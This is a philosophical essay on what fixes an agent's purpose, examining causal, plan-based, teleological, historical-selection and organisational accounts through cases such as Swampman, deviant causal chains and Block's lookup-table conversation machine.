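Capraru distinguishes basic causalism, which holds only that people's reasons cause their actions, from essential causalism, which adds that causing the action is what makes something the reason for which a person acted. Only essential causalism puts inner causes into the supervenience base. A defender of the pattern view could accept that Amelie's desire caused her trip and still hold that how she would have behaved in other circumstances made Carol its purpose.

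### Would she have gone anyway?

Megan Fritts, whom Capraru discusses, tries to meet Davidson's challenge in that way. She is among the philosophers who explain an action by the larger action it is part of, as when a woman says she is starting the car because she is visiting her grandmother. On Fritts's account, Amelie is travelling because she is meeting Carol, which requires that Amelie would not be travelling if she weren't meeting Carol.

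Fritts herself considers a difficulty for this account. She imagines going to buy eggs and believing that she is going because she needs them for omelettes, when in fact she is going because she is attracted to the farmer who runs the egg stall. It seems that she would have gone for the eggs even if the farmer had been away, in which case the test implies that the farmer was not her reason. Fritts answers that the omelettes were not motivating her, and that something besides the farmer's absence would have had to change for them to do so. In the situation most like the real one, with only the farmer missing, she would have stayed at home.

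Capraru thinks a different example avoids this answer. A shopper goes to the supermarket because avocados are 30 per cent off on Thursdays. He is also running out of Greek yogurt, which would have been reason enough to go, but he never thinks of it because the avocados come to mind first. Without the discount, he would have thought of the yogurt and gone anyway.

Compare him with a man who sets out for yogurt but would have gone for the avocados if he had had plenty of yogurt. Both men go to the supermarket if avocados are cheap or they are low on yogurt, and both stay at home otherwise, so asking whether they would have gone can't tell them apart. But if a stall outside the supermarket were selling avocados at the same discount, the first man would probably buy some and go home, while the second would carry on to the dairy shelves. Backup reasons therefore defeat Fritts's simple test, much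 as the offer of salmon defeated a simple definition of the cat's goal, but they don't show that two people could share all their dispositions and differ in purpose.

Davidson's theory nevertheless allows such a pair, because it makes purpose depend on which desire caused the action. Defining causation by what would have happened otherwise may not rule the pair out. On one such account, which Capraru describes, Amelie's desire to meet Carol is a cause if she would have stayed at home without it, with everything else unchanged. This test requires a change in Amelie rather than in her circumstances, and there may be no outward circumstance that would alter that one desire and nothing else.

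In *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, Stout (1991) accepts much of the causal theory but thinks it explains things in the wrong order. He agrees that activity is intentional when the right intention causes it in the right way. But he objects that having an intention depends on how a person would behave in an indefinite number of hypothetical situations, so we need to understand purposeful activity before we can say what an intention is.

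Stout starts instead with explanations such as "Boris returned the jacket because he could not afford it". This cites a fact about Boris's finances, where Davidson would cite Boris's belief about them. An obvious objection is that Boris may have misread his bank statement and returned a jacket he could afford. Stout doesn't deny that beliefs can cause actions, but he holds that we can attribute beliefs only to an agent whose activity already adapts itself to what there is good reason to do. For Stout, then, purpose requires this adaptive causal process, but not a separate inner state that we could identify without considering how the agent would act. His view is therefore closer than Davidson's to the claim about dispositions.

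### The climber who lets go

A person's desire can make sense of a movement and cause it without the person acting on purpose. In 1964 Roderick Chisholm imagined a man who wants to inherit a fortune and believes that he will if he kills his uncle. His desire and belief agitate him so much that he drives badly and kills his uncle by accident. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) quotes a later example of Davidson's, about a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His belief and desire make sense of letting go, and they cause it, but he neither chooses to let go nor does so intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* compares the movement to one that a muscle twitch or a gust of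 wind might produce.

Philosophers call such a sequence a deviant causal chain. In the climber's case, the deviation occurs between the desire and the movement, but it can also occur after the movement. Davidson describes a man who shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which tramples the victim to death. The man fired on purpose and wanted his victim dead, but he did not intend to kill him by causing a stampede.

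The causal theorist has to say what the right kind of chain is. Keil (2007), in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, sorts attempts to do this into three groups. Some philosophers specify the mental cause more closely. They might say that the climber had a desire and a belief but had not formed an intention to let go, and that only an intention can make a movement purposive. But we can change the story so that he does form the intention and plans to act on it in a minute, but horror at his decision makes him lose his grip at once.

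Others leave the details to science, as H. P. Grice did with a similar problem about perception. They point to ordinary actions and say that a desire causes an action in the right way if it works as it does in those cases. Alvin Goldman, for example, required wants and beliefs to cause an action "in the characteristic way". Stout warns that this account is circular if we can recognise the characteristic way only by first checking whether the person acted intentionally.

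Another strategy requires that the intention cause the movement immediately, leaving no time for nervousness to intervene. But nerve signals always come between an intention and a hand movement, so the theorist must still answer the original question by explaining why those signals are harmless and the trembling is not.

In 1963 Davidson hoped to state sufficient conditions for intentional action. Ten years later he had given up, concluding that the freedom to act is a causal power but that nobody can define it without using the notion of intention. Keil defends this pessimism. It is compatible with the causal theory, since inner causes might be necessary for purpose even if no one can say exactly which causal chains suffice. But it means that Davidson's base must include the route from desire to movement as well as the desire.

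The climber is less of a problem for the claim that dispositions fix purpose, because he and the murderer have different dispositions at the time, even though they make the same movement. If the rope had also been clipped to his harness, opening his hands would have achieved nothing. A man who meant to drop his partner would then have reached for the clip. The unnerved climber's hands would still have opened, but he would not have tried anything else.

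### Explanation by plan

Alston (1986), in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, thinks causal theorists mistakenly look for purpose in what precedes an action. Someone who says she is opening a window to let in some air seems to be describing what she is now doing rather than how her action came about.

Alston's example is a man who opens the refrigerator to get a beer. As he does it, he keeps track of where his hand is, how firmly he is gripping the handle and whether the door is moving, mostly without noticing. If the handle sticks, he tries something else. A representation of goals and means guides him, which Alston calls an action plan. To say that the man opened the refrigerator in order to get a beer is to say that the plan guiding him included opening it because he believed this would enable him to get one.

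The man may also believe that opening the door will displace some air, but that belief isn't part of his plan, because nothing he does depends on whether the air moves. Goals and means also have different roles. He cares about pulling the handle only while it helps to open the door, so if the door swung open by itself, he would lose interest in the handle and reach for the bottle.

Several cases suggest that an agent's purpose depends on the plan guiding the act rather than on an earlier cause. Suppose a man goes to the refrigerator because he wants tonic water for his gin. As he starts to open the door, he decides he would rather have a cold beer, and carries on. From then on he is opening the door to get a beer, though his desire for tonic started the action. Alston imagines a person in whom plans sometimes appear without any prior desire. If such a plan is guiding the man's hand towards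 the beer, his purpose is still to get a beer. These cases give good reason to doubt that a purpose must be an antecedent cause, though a causal theorist could adapt the theory by requiring the cause to keep operating during the act.

Alston grants that having the plan in use helps to cause what the man does. He says only that we presuppose this when we state someone's purpose, and that we leave the mechanism open. He also claims to avoid deviant causal chains, because a plan that operates during the action leaves no gap where a chain could go astray. That claim is too strong, because the plan can operate during the movement and still cause it in a deviant way, as when another person reads the plan and moves the man's arm.

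Alston holds that an agent's purpose depends on his present inner organisation, specifically on which plan is guiding him, and not on his past. Much of what Alston says about plans concerns what the agent would do if, for example, a door handle stuck or the door swung open, and this is already part of the agent's dispositions. But Alston also requires a representation. If something could make all the same corrections without one, it would have no purpose on his account, even though it behaved no differently.

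### Taylor and Schueler: purpose as basic

Richard Taylor, who had attacked the 1943 cybernetics paper, argued in *Action and Purpose* (1966) that no set of causes amounts to a purpose. In one of his examples, a shy man in an audience badly wants to catch the speaker's attention. The desire makes him fidget, and the fidgeting catches the speaker's eye. He gets what he wants because he wants it, but he doesn't fidget in order to get it. Taylor concluded that "in order to" expresses a basic kind of explanation, which we cannot translate into talk about causes.

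Purposes could supervene on behaviour without reducing to it, so Taylor could still accept that two people with the same dispositions must have the same purposes. His example requires only that purpose not consist in a desire's having caused a movement. The shy man's dispositions differ from those of a man trying to catch the speaker's eye, because the shy man would have fidgeted even if the speaker had been blind.

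In 2009 G. F. Schueler defended the reality of purposes against philosophers who expect brain science to show that nobody has any. Frederick attributes two arguments to him. First, a man running down the street to escape from some thugs is usually directly aware of his purpose, and doesn't discover it by observing himself and forming a theory. We believe in electrons, by contrast, only because theories that mention them succeed, and a better theory might do without them. Second, working something out is itself a purposeful activity. If people had to work out each of their purposes, they would also have to work out the purpose of the working out, and so on without end.

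Frederick accepts that people don't normally infer their own purposes but denies that this protects them from error. In one experiment, people who glimpsed a black four of hearts reported an ordinary card, either a red four of hearts or a black four of spades, and they made this mistake without inferring what they saw. Evolution might similarly have given us a simple but false way of seeing ourselves because it predicts well enough, just as Newton's theory is false but predicts well enough for planning space flights. I find nothing in Schueler's regress that rules out this reply, since people can be mistaken even when they don't infer.

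Schueler describes acting with a purpose as a state of the agent, often a conscious one, which suggests that purpose needs something inner. But his arguments are about how people know their purposes. A person could be directly aware of what they are disposed to do, so the arguments don't show that the person's purpose depends on anything more than those dispositions.

### Sehon's teleology and Mele's Martians

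Scott Sehon agrees with Taylor that purposive explanation is not causal, but says more about how to identify the right purpose. He relies on the principles that people act in ways that suit their goals, given their circumstances and beliefs, and that they have goals worth pursuing from their point of view. To find Amelie's purpose, we look for the goal that makes the best rational sense of what she does and would do. If Carol had moved to Boston, Amelie would have bought a ticket to Boston, which makes sense if she was trying to see Carol but not if she was trying to see Steve. Sehon and Löhrer applied the same kind of test to Mary and her asparagus.

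Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro hold that the reason that explains an action is the one that makes most sense of it. Capraru objects that on this view people would always act for the best of their reasons, which would leave little room for procrastination or drinking too much. Sehon can avoid this result, but he needs counterfactuals to do so. If a man would have put off his tax return whenever it was due, we have evidence that he wasn't waiting for a better moment, even if waiting would have been more sensible.

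Alfred Mele, who defends the causal theory, challenged Sehon and other non-causal theorists with Davidson's question: if causes don't make it true that someone pursued one goal and not another, what does? He also gave an example in which a goal seems to fit the behaviour perfectly although the agent isn't pursuing it. A man called Norm is climbing a ladder to fetch his hat when Martians secretly take over his body and move his limbs just as he means to move them. Norm thinks he is still climbing. Mele concluded that the movements count as Norm's action only if his own intention causes them.

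Sehon replied by appealing again to what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose Norm had remembered that his hat was in the kitchen. If the Martians would have marched him up the ladder regardless, his movements were not directed at getting the hat, and Sehon can say so without mentioning causes. This reply works well if the Martians have plans of their own. If they would instead carry out every change of mind Norm could have, the reply no longer shows that his movements weren't directed at getting the hat. But it is also much less clear in that case that he has stopped acting, since the Martians would be doing what his nerves normally do.

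Capraru grants that non-causal theorists have answered Davidson, but raises a new challenge. If reasons don't cause actions, it looks like an enormous coincidence that people often do what they have reason to do. Sehon holds that every purposive act has some causal story behind it, but that these stories have nothing in common from the standpoint of physical science. Capraru answers that they may have something in common at a higher level, such as that of cognitive science. Similarly, biologists use natural selection to explain why so many traits help the organisms that have them, although selection has no single description in physics.

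This is a strong argument for basic causalism, but a weaker one for the claim that causing is what makes something a purpose. Capraru asks why any other mark of purpose should turn up exactly where causing does. But if a purpose is a pattern in what people would do, and desires produce that pattern, then the pattern and the causing will naturally occur together. Sehon's test uses only an agent's dispositions, her circumstances and a standard of what makes sense. On his account, two agents alike in all three could not differ in purpose, even if different causes moved them, unless something else can settle a purpose when these three do not.

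### Butterfill: two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill rejects the assumption, shared by all sides in the disputes so far, that one account should cover every purposive action. He considers Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. The lilies might cheer her because she loves lilies, or because she likes being given any flowers. What makes one of these, rather than the other, Ashwin's reason?

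Butterfill describes two answers. The Mentalist says that Ashwin's reason depends on his state of mind. On this view, Sarah's love of lilies is his reason because he acts on the belief that she loves them. The Teleologist says that his reason depends on how the action normally works. If buying lilies normally succeeds because the other person likes them, then Sarah's liking them is Ashwin's reason. The two could agree about people's reasons in every case, because each can define the other's favoured facts in terms of her own, but they would still disagree about what makes something a person's reason.

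In another of Butterfill's examples, Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him and knows that she is very rich. He is sure that favouritism doesn't impress rich people, but the thought of her wealth drives him to favour her anyway. As in the climber's case, his belief helps to cause what he does without being a reason for it. Butterfill infers that the Mentalist must require the agent to see the consideration as a reason, not just believe it.

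Rats presumably can't do that, but Butterfill argues that rats act purposively, citing experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learned to press a lever for sugar solution, which it liked. The experimenters then made the rat ill, so that it became averse to the solution, but didn't let it taste any. When the rat returned to the lever, it pressed as hard as a rat that still liked sugar. It stopped once it had received some solution and shown its aversion. Butterfill thinks the rat was pressing to get the sugar and did not yet know that it would dislike it.

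In this simplified form the evidence isn't decisive, since a rat pressing out of fixed habit might also continue until something unpleasant followed. Butterfill notes that the real experiments had controls that he leaves out. Even so, the test for purpose depends only on what the rat does when the value of the result changes, and requires nothing as sophisticated as thinking about reasons.

For the other kind of action, Butterfill imagines a driver who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. The Teleologist explains an action by the conditions under which it normally succeeds, and those conditions always count in its favour. The Teleologist therefore can't say that the driver is acting irrationally by his own standards, as the Mentalist easily can. The example works only if we agree that the driver really is trying to impress his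 passenger. Someone might answer that he is overtaking for the thrill of it, or that he has momentarily stopped believing that bad driving won't impress her.

If Butterfill is right, what makes an action purposive varies. When someone acts because she is aware of a reason, her action's purpose depends on a state of mind, but a rat pressing a lever, or a man running for a bus without considering why running should help, needs only a goal and a fact about how such actions work. Teleologists disagree about what that fact is. Stout thinks it is what the action is suited to achieve, while Ruth Millikan thinks it is what earlier actions of the same kind achieved and why that success led to their being repeated.

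## The view that purpose depends on past selection

On Millikan's view, we could know everything a rat would do in every circumstance and still not know what it was pressing a lever for. We would also need to know what pressing had achieved in the past. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, treats her work as a refinement of an idea the American philosopher Larry Wright published in 1973. But Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, reads Wright's "because" differently and denies that her analysis of function overlaps with his at all.

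### Wright's two formulas

In 1976 Wright analysed goal-directed behaviour like this:

An agent S does B for the sake of G if and only if

(i) B tends to bring about G, and

(ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A cat creeps through long grass because creeping tends to bring it within reach of a bird. Creeping also flattens the grass, but that isn't why the cat creeps. The second condition therefore separates goals from side effects, which Beer's slogan could not do. The word "tends" allows for cases where the bird escapes.

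His analysis of functions is similar:

X has the function Z if and only if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound. *Function and Teleology* compares the heart with windscreen wipers, which manufacturers put on cars because they clear away water. Similarly, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the throbbing does not explain why hearts are there.

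A lucky benefit doesn't count as a function either. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of fruit flies, which develop faster in the heat and end up smaller. A fly needs to be larger where the air is dry, because small flies lose moisture too quickly. Where one Middle Eastern population lives, the hot places are humid, so the flies grow to the right size. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, and flies with the same metabolism end up small where they need to be large. Godfrey-Smith denies that the metabolism has the function of adjusting the flies' size, even in the Middle East, because the flies would have had it whether or not it helped them.

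It is harder to see how something's effects could explain why it is there. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes the philosopher Robert Cummins, who objected that a heart's pumping is causally irrelevant to its presence, since a heart can't pump until it exists.

Millikan thinks that when Wright applies "because" to behaviour, he means only that what an agent is disposed to do closely matches what tends to bring about the goal. For example, the cat creeps and pounces in the situations where each tends to work. If that is all "because" means, two cats with the same dispositions in the same surroundings must have the same goals, and Wright's analysis is a version of the pattern view.

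Millikan objects that any standard for how strong the match must be would be arbitrary. She adds that it would make an unsuccessful attempt a borderline case of purpose, though a cat that never catches anything is still plainly stalking. Her most important criticism is that Wright leaves no useful distinction between having the right dispositions and having them for the right reason.

### The gas leak

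Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that Wright's formula for functions also applies to things that have no function. In his example, a scientist builds a laser that uses chlorine gas from a rubber hose. The hose splits, and the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The split is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the split is there. According to the formula, releasing gas is therefore the function of the split, even though the split is only a fault.

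Godfrey-Smith adapts Boorse's examples to describe a small rock that holds up a larger one in a fast stream. The small rock would wash away without the weight on top of it, so it is there because it holds up the larger rock. But holding up the larger rock isn't its function.

Millikan avoids these cases by requiring a history of copying and selection. Neither the split in the hose nor the rock was copied from earlier ones that were selected for gassing scientists or propping up other rocks. Buller gives a standard formula for this kind of theory, on which a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in its evolutionary history, it was selected over alternatives because it had produced that effect.

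This also answers Cummins. My heart's pumping can't explain why I have a heart, but the pumping of my ancestors' hearts can, because it helped them survive and have children with hearts.

### What Millikan adds

Millikan calls what a thing is for, in this historical sense, its proper function. Roughly, something can get a proper function in either of two ways:

1. It is a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and it exists partly because they did.
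2. Something else produced it as a means of performing the producer's own function.

The heart got its function in the first way. The second way allows new things to have functions. If a chameleon turns a shade that no chameleon has turned before, the new shade has the function of hiding this chameleon on this branch, because the mechanism in its skin has the function of matching the background. Millikan argues that people's conscious intentions also have proper functions, and that these functions coincide with what the people intend.

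The physician William Harvey announced the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, knowing nothing about natural selection. Several philosophers, including Wright, concluded that selection can't be part of what "function" means. Millikan replies that she is defining what functions are, not what people have in mind when they use the word. Her definition is like the discovery that water is H₂O, which showed what people had been talking about all along. She means the definition to cover purpose as well as function.

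The chief advantage of this view is that it allows things to fail to do what they are for. A defective can opener is for opening cans even if it will never open one. Boorse thought that functions were contributions to goals, but Grim (1977), in *Further Notes on Functions*, objects that some things with functions never contribute to any goal. In one of his examples, a crab named Charlie lives alone in an aquarium and will never meet an attacker, but the function of his claws is still to ward off attackers. In another, a blue-eyed white cat named Snowball is incurably deaf, but the function of her ears is still to hear.

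Charlie is a problem only for theories that base function on what a thing actually does. His claws would ward off an attacker if one came, so their dispositions are enough to explain their function. Snowball's ears would not hear in any circumstances. Millikan's theory has a clear advantage here, because earlier cats' ears did hear, and that is partly why cats have ears.

Cummins could reply that Snowball's ears are defective because they can't do what other cats' ears do. But Millikan would ask why they count as ears at all if ears are defined by what they can do. She adds that failure may even be typical, as when most mating displays attract no mate. Paul Sheldon Davies raised the same question against historical theories, arguing that they can't allow for malfunction either. If selection favoured ears that hear, deaf ears don't seem to belong to the kind it favoured. Sullivan-Bissett (2016),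 in *Malfunction defended*, concludes that the theories need adjusting. The obvious adjustment is to classify ears by descent instead of ability, which is already close to Millikan's approach.

Millikan also doubts that we can describe the relevant dispositions without mentioning history. A mouse will run from a cat, but not underwater, at a thousand degrees or just after swallowing cyanide. If we say that it runs in normal conditions, "normal" can't just mean the conditions most mice are in. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, most mice would be in space, and in those conditions the remaining mouse would explode rather than run from a cat. Millikan concludes that "normal" must refer to something like the conditions in which earlier mice's dispositions helped them survive.

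This is a good objection to defining a mouse's goal by what it would do in normal conditions. It is weaker against the claim that dispositions fix purpose, because a mouse's dispositions include what it would do in any conditions, even in space. We could find the goal by looking at the circumstances in which the mouse corrects its course, without first deciding which ones are normal.

History does help with Tugby's bird of prey, which only ever wounds its victims. Even if the bird would spare them however easy they were to kill, Millikan could say that its strike is for killing, because its ancestors' strikes did kill prey and the species survived by eating them.

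### Swampman

On Millikan's view, what an agent is for, and what its actions are for, depend on its history of selection, H, as well as its dispositions, D:

P(x) = F(D(x), H(x))

Two agents with the same dispositions could then have different purposes because their histories differ. In 1987 Davidson described the most famous pair of this kind. He imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

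Davidson thought Swampman had no thoughts. It can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and it can't mean "house" by the sound it makes, because it never learned the word in the presence of houses. On his causal theory, Swampman does nothing on purpose, because it has no beliefs or desires.

Millikan had described a similar double in 1984 and reached much the same conclusion for a different reason. The double wasn't produced by reproduction, and nothing with a function made it. Its heart therefore isn't for pumping blood, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching isn't for anything.

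This is hard to accept. Suppose that on his first evening Swampman goes to the refrigerator, pulls the handle, pulls harder when it sticks, and takes out a beer. It certainly looks as if he wanted one. Millikan replies that fool's gold looks like gold. In our world, nothing has such complicated dispositions without a history of selection, so dispositions are an excellent sign of purpose. Turning litmus paper red is likewise an excellent sign that something is an acid, but it isn't what makes it one.

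Someone who thinks that dispositions fix purpose can accept the same facts. On this view, a history of selection is good evidence that an agent has purposes, because selection is how agents normally come to have them, but an agent that got the same dispositions by accident would have the same purposes. Similarly, a diamond made in a laboratory is still a diamond. Those who think purpose depends on past selection see it as more like sunburn, because a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a lamp could produce exactly the same damage.

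Millikan thinks purposes are like sunburn mainly because purposes can fail. She claims that nothing about her double could be defective or go wrong, because there is nothing it is supposed to do. This is plausible for the double's heart. If one of the valves sticks, we may wish it would open, but perhaps opening is not its job. The claim is less plausible for the whole agent. If someone has locked the refrigerator, Swampman pulls at the door, looks for the key and finally goes out to buy a beer. He seems to have failed and tried again, and this does not depend on his ancestry.

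Millikan suspects that people resist the historical view because they think they know their own intentions completely just by being conscious of them, and nobody is conscious of evolutionary history. She answers that what we mean by a word can also depend on our relations to the world outside our heads. Her answer removes one objection to the historical view, but it doesn't give a reason to think Swampman lacks purposes.

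John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter instead proposed a forward-looking theory, in which a trait's function depends on its present propensity to succeed under selection. Swampman's heart would then have a function as soon as it existed. Godfrey-Smith thinks function depends on past selection, but only recent selection, which explains why a trait has lasted even if it first arose for some other reason. Swampman would still have no functions on his account.

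### Goals as self-maintenance

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to explain success and failure without appealing to evolutionary history. They take the organisational approach, which starts from the fact that living things keep themselves going. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump, and the heart needs them too. Pumping is the heart's function because the rest of the body depends on it now.

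They extend this to behaviour. A habit guides what an animal does, and each time the animal acts on the habit, it strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. One habit alone is more like a parasite than an agent, but a web of habits that depend on one another can form an identity that the animal's behaviour maintains. Particular goals serve wider ones, and the widest goal is to maintain the whole web.

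Barandiaran and Rama argue that a goal can't just be a state the agent tends to end up in, because then no agent could ever fail, and every animal's ultimate goal would be to die. They look instead at what happens after a setback. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale. He finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, goes out to a shop that has run out of his brand, and then gets some from a café. After each failure he tries another means to the same goal. If they had all failed, he would have had to give up that goal and find another way to enjoy the party.

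Barandiaran and Rama test the account on a mistake that babies make. A baby who has found a toy under one cloth several times will often reach there again, even after watching someone hide it under another. They treat this as a breakdown in coordination between the baby's goals and habits, so they can call it an error without asking what babies' reaching was selected for.

On their view, an agent's goals supervene on its behaviour and inner organisation, together with the environment that supports that organisation. Swampman would have goals, because his organs and habits would depend on one another just as Davidson's did. But a machine that looked up each movement in a vast table could behave exactly like him and have no goals, if nothing in it depended on its behaviour to keep going.

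The organisational account may still depend on history. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, classes it with Wright's theory because it explains why the parts of an organism exist by what they do. A heart beating at noon is there partly because it was beating five minutes earlier. If functions require such past activity, Swampman's organs have none in his first instant but gain them within minutes. They have functions immediately if it is enough that they depend on one another now. Barandiaran and Rama seem to intend this second reading, since they call their account a "synchronic alternative" to selection, meaning that it considers the organism at one time.

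It is also doubtful that every goal helps to maintain an agent. A hunger striker's goal may do so, because the identity being maintained is a way of behaving, which for a campaigner may include fasting. The goal of giving up one's whole way of life and becoming a different sort of person is harder to reconcile with the claim.

### Learning and natural selection

A cuckoo chick only hours old, and still blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest with its back. Natural selection favoured this because it removes rivals for food, so the pushing has that function. But it doesn't follow that the chick is trying to get rid of rivals. Selection took place among earlier cuckoos, and nothing in this chick's own life has made it push because of what pushing achieves.

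A dog that wants to get out of a garden barks, scratches at the gate and pushes with its nose until it happens to lift the latch and the gate opens. After a few such accidents, it goes straight to the latch. The dog's own experience has selected lifting from among the things it tried, because lifting opened the gate. Here it makes sense to say that getting out is the dog's purpose, as it does on Short's account of Peirce.

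So natural selection can explain what the bird of prey's strike is for, but that isn't enough to establish that the bird is trying to kill. Natural selection can also give animals the ability to learn, which lets them acquire purposes of their own.

Learning fits Wright's formula better than it fits some of the versions that replaced it. Godfrey-Smith discusses Fred Dretske's account, in which learning recruits an inner state to cause a movement because that state indicates something about the world. In the dog's case, a state that indicates the latch comes to control the lifting. That state is where it is because of what it does, as Wright requires, but it isn't a copy of earlier states that did the same. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks adding lineages to the formula makes it harder to include Dretske's cases. Millikan says her definition covers learned behaviour, and her second way of getting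 a function is one way it could, since animals' brains evolved to learn.

Trial and error can't explain every purpose, because people often do things for the first time. On the first morning Ruth walked to the station, she had never caught that train. She may have compared walking with other ways of getting there and chosen it for its expected result. This is still selection within one life, but it took place in her thought.

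How an agent learned a behaviour usually affects its dispositions. Suppose a second dog learned to lift the latch because its owner gave it a biscuit each time. The two dogs now make the same movements, but if the biscuits stopped, the second would soon stop lifting the latch. If it instead carried on without biscuits, and stopped only when the gate no longer opened, it would be more natural to say that it now lifts the latch to get out, even though it first learned to do so for biscuits.

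## Whether agents that behave alike can differ in purpose

The two dogs lifted the latch for different purposes, and they behaved differently once the biscuits stopped. To refute the claim that dispositions fix purpose, a critic needs behavioural twins, agents that would behave alike in every circumstance but differ in purpose. Examples about purpose tend not to involve twins. The American philosopher Ned Block points out that the same motions may be a throw if one mental cause produces them and a dance to get rid of ants if another does. But if the ants left, the dancer would stop and the thrower would not. Philosophers who have described exact twins have mostly been arguing about pain, intelligence or desire. A critic who uses their cases must still show that a twin without a mind like ours also lacks our purpose.

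### Hiding a pain

Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain, such as wincing or sweating. If they mention that they are in agony, they do so in a pleasant voice. In a later version, they have also stopped talking about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may still think that he will scream and disgrace his family if the pain lasts another minute.

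Putnam was arguing against logical behaviourism. By then its defenders no longer claimed to translate all talk of the mind into talk of behaviour, but they still held that statements about pain entail some statements about behaviour. If Putnam's story is coherent, they were wrong, because the fact that people are in pain does not by itself entail anything about how they behave.

People hide pain on purpose, so we can turn the story into a case about purpose. Somebody touches a hot poker to one of these silent spartans and to a man from a people who feel no pain, and neither man's face moves. The spartan is keeping his face still for his family's honour, while the painless man is not doing anything. If they would behave alike in every circumstance, dispositional behaviour does not fix purpose.

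A super-spartan and a man who feels no pain probably would not behave alike in all outward circumstances. Putnam supposes that we convert a super-spartan to our own way of thinking, after which he starts to wince. Arguing with someone is an outward circumstance, and no argument would make the painless man wince. Putnam also says that super-spartans dislike pain, so one of them would presumably choose the less painful of two medicines if he had a respectable excuse. We could stipulate a spartan whom nobody could convert, tire out or take by surprise, and who would never use such an excuse. He would then differ from the painless man only in his private effort to keep still, and it is hard to recognise something as an effort if nothing could weaken it.

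Putnam thought that even then we could find out what the spartans felt. He imagined scientists decoding waves from their brains into unspoken thoughts. This answers the complaint that the story is untestable, but the evidence comes from inside the spartans, so it doesn't help someone who thinks outward dispositions are enough.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could share all their actual and potential behaviour even if only one was intelligent, in the sense of having any thought or reason at all. His example is a machine that converses by teletype for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation people could type in that time where one party's remarks all make sense. To make the machine's replies convincing, they choose ones that a particular person, Aunt Bertha, might give.

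Block's machine stores a list of conversations. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and adds that it would be just as unintelligent if the list had arisen by a cosmic accident. He denies it intelligence because it does so little processing, so unlike Millikan he doesn't rely on its history. He also extends the example to behaviour in general. Because a robot's senses need only distinguish a finite number of stimuli, it could in principle look up what to do after every possible sequence of them.

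The list grows extremely fast. Block takes an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. The number of possible conversations of n sentences is then

(10¹⁵)ⁿ = 10¹⁵ⁿ

Two sentences give 10³⁰ conversations. Six give 10⁹⁰, which exceeds the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and an hour's talk of 100 sentences gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰. A machine that stored just one reply to each remark would need fewer entries, because only the questioner's 50 sentences could vary, but it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰. If the questioner could choose from only a thousand remarks each time, it would need 10¹⁵⁰.

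Suppose that the real Aunt Bertha wants her nephew to come for Christmas. Whatever he talks about, she brings the conversation back to the visit, and if he says he has to work, she suggests he come the day after. The machine would do the same. On the behaviourist account of desire, which Block sets out in *Troubles with Functionalism*, wanting something just is having a certain set of dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs, so the machine also wants him to come.

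Block's argument about intelligence doesn't show otherwise, unless only things that can think have purposes, and rats seem to press levers for sugar without much thought. We also can't simply apply his explanation of why the machine seems intelligent to its apparent purposes. He says that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But the programmers included the invitation to the nephew because Bertha would have made it, and none of them need want him to come for Christmas. If the machine isn't trying to get him to come, then it has used every available means of persuading him even though neither it nor its makers wanted him there.

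### What a Peircean would say of the table

On Short's reading of Peirce, Block's machine has no final cause of its own, for the same reason as the chess program that looks up its moves in a table. When her nephew says he has to work, Bertha suggests another day because her first invitation failed and she still wants to see him, whereas the machine types the next sentence of a stored conversation. It never varies its means by trial, though it appears to notice that one means has failed and try another. Its random choice among conversations introduces some chance variation, but whether a reply worked has no effect on whether the machine keeps it.

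Peirce's example of the shot at the eagle suggests that a Peircean might instead find the final causation in the programmers' compiling of the list, since they choose sentences so that the machine will sound like Bertha. Once they have finished, the machine is like the bullet after it has left the rifle, except that the programmers have already allowed for every way the eagle might swerve. If the list came about by accident, there was no final causation at any stage.

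This is a better reason for distinguishing the twins than the machine's lack of intelligence, because it concerns purpose directly. But trial may not be the right test. If Bertha prepared an answer to every excuse the night before, she isn't experimenting during the conversation either. A Peircean can reply that she chose those answers by considering what each would achieve, and that she would look for new ones if they ran out. But the machine would also have a new answer ready. The two differ only in how they get their answers, and someone who thinks dispositions are enough will ask why that should matter.

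### A body steered from elsewhere

Christopher Peacocke describes a case in which remote controllers steer a body that behaves like an ordinary person. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* gives a detailed case of this sort, based on Block's machine. Surgeons remove your brain and fit wireless devices to the severed nerves, and a computer with a vast set of spreadsheets takes over your body. At each moment, the computer looks up the state of your senses in one column, the signal to send to your muscles in a second, and the sheet to open next in a third. Your body has all the dispositions it would have had with your brain.

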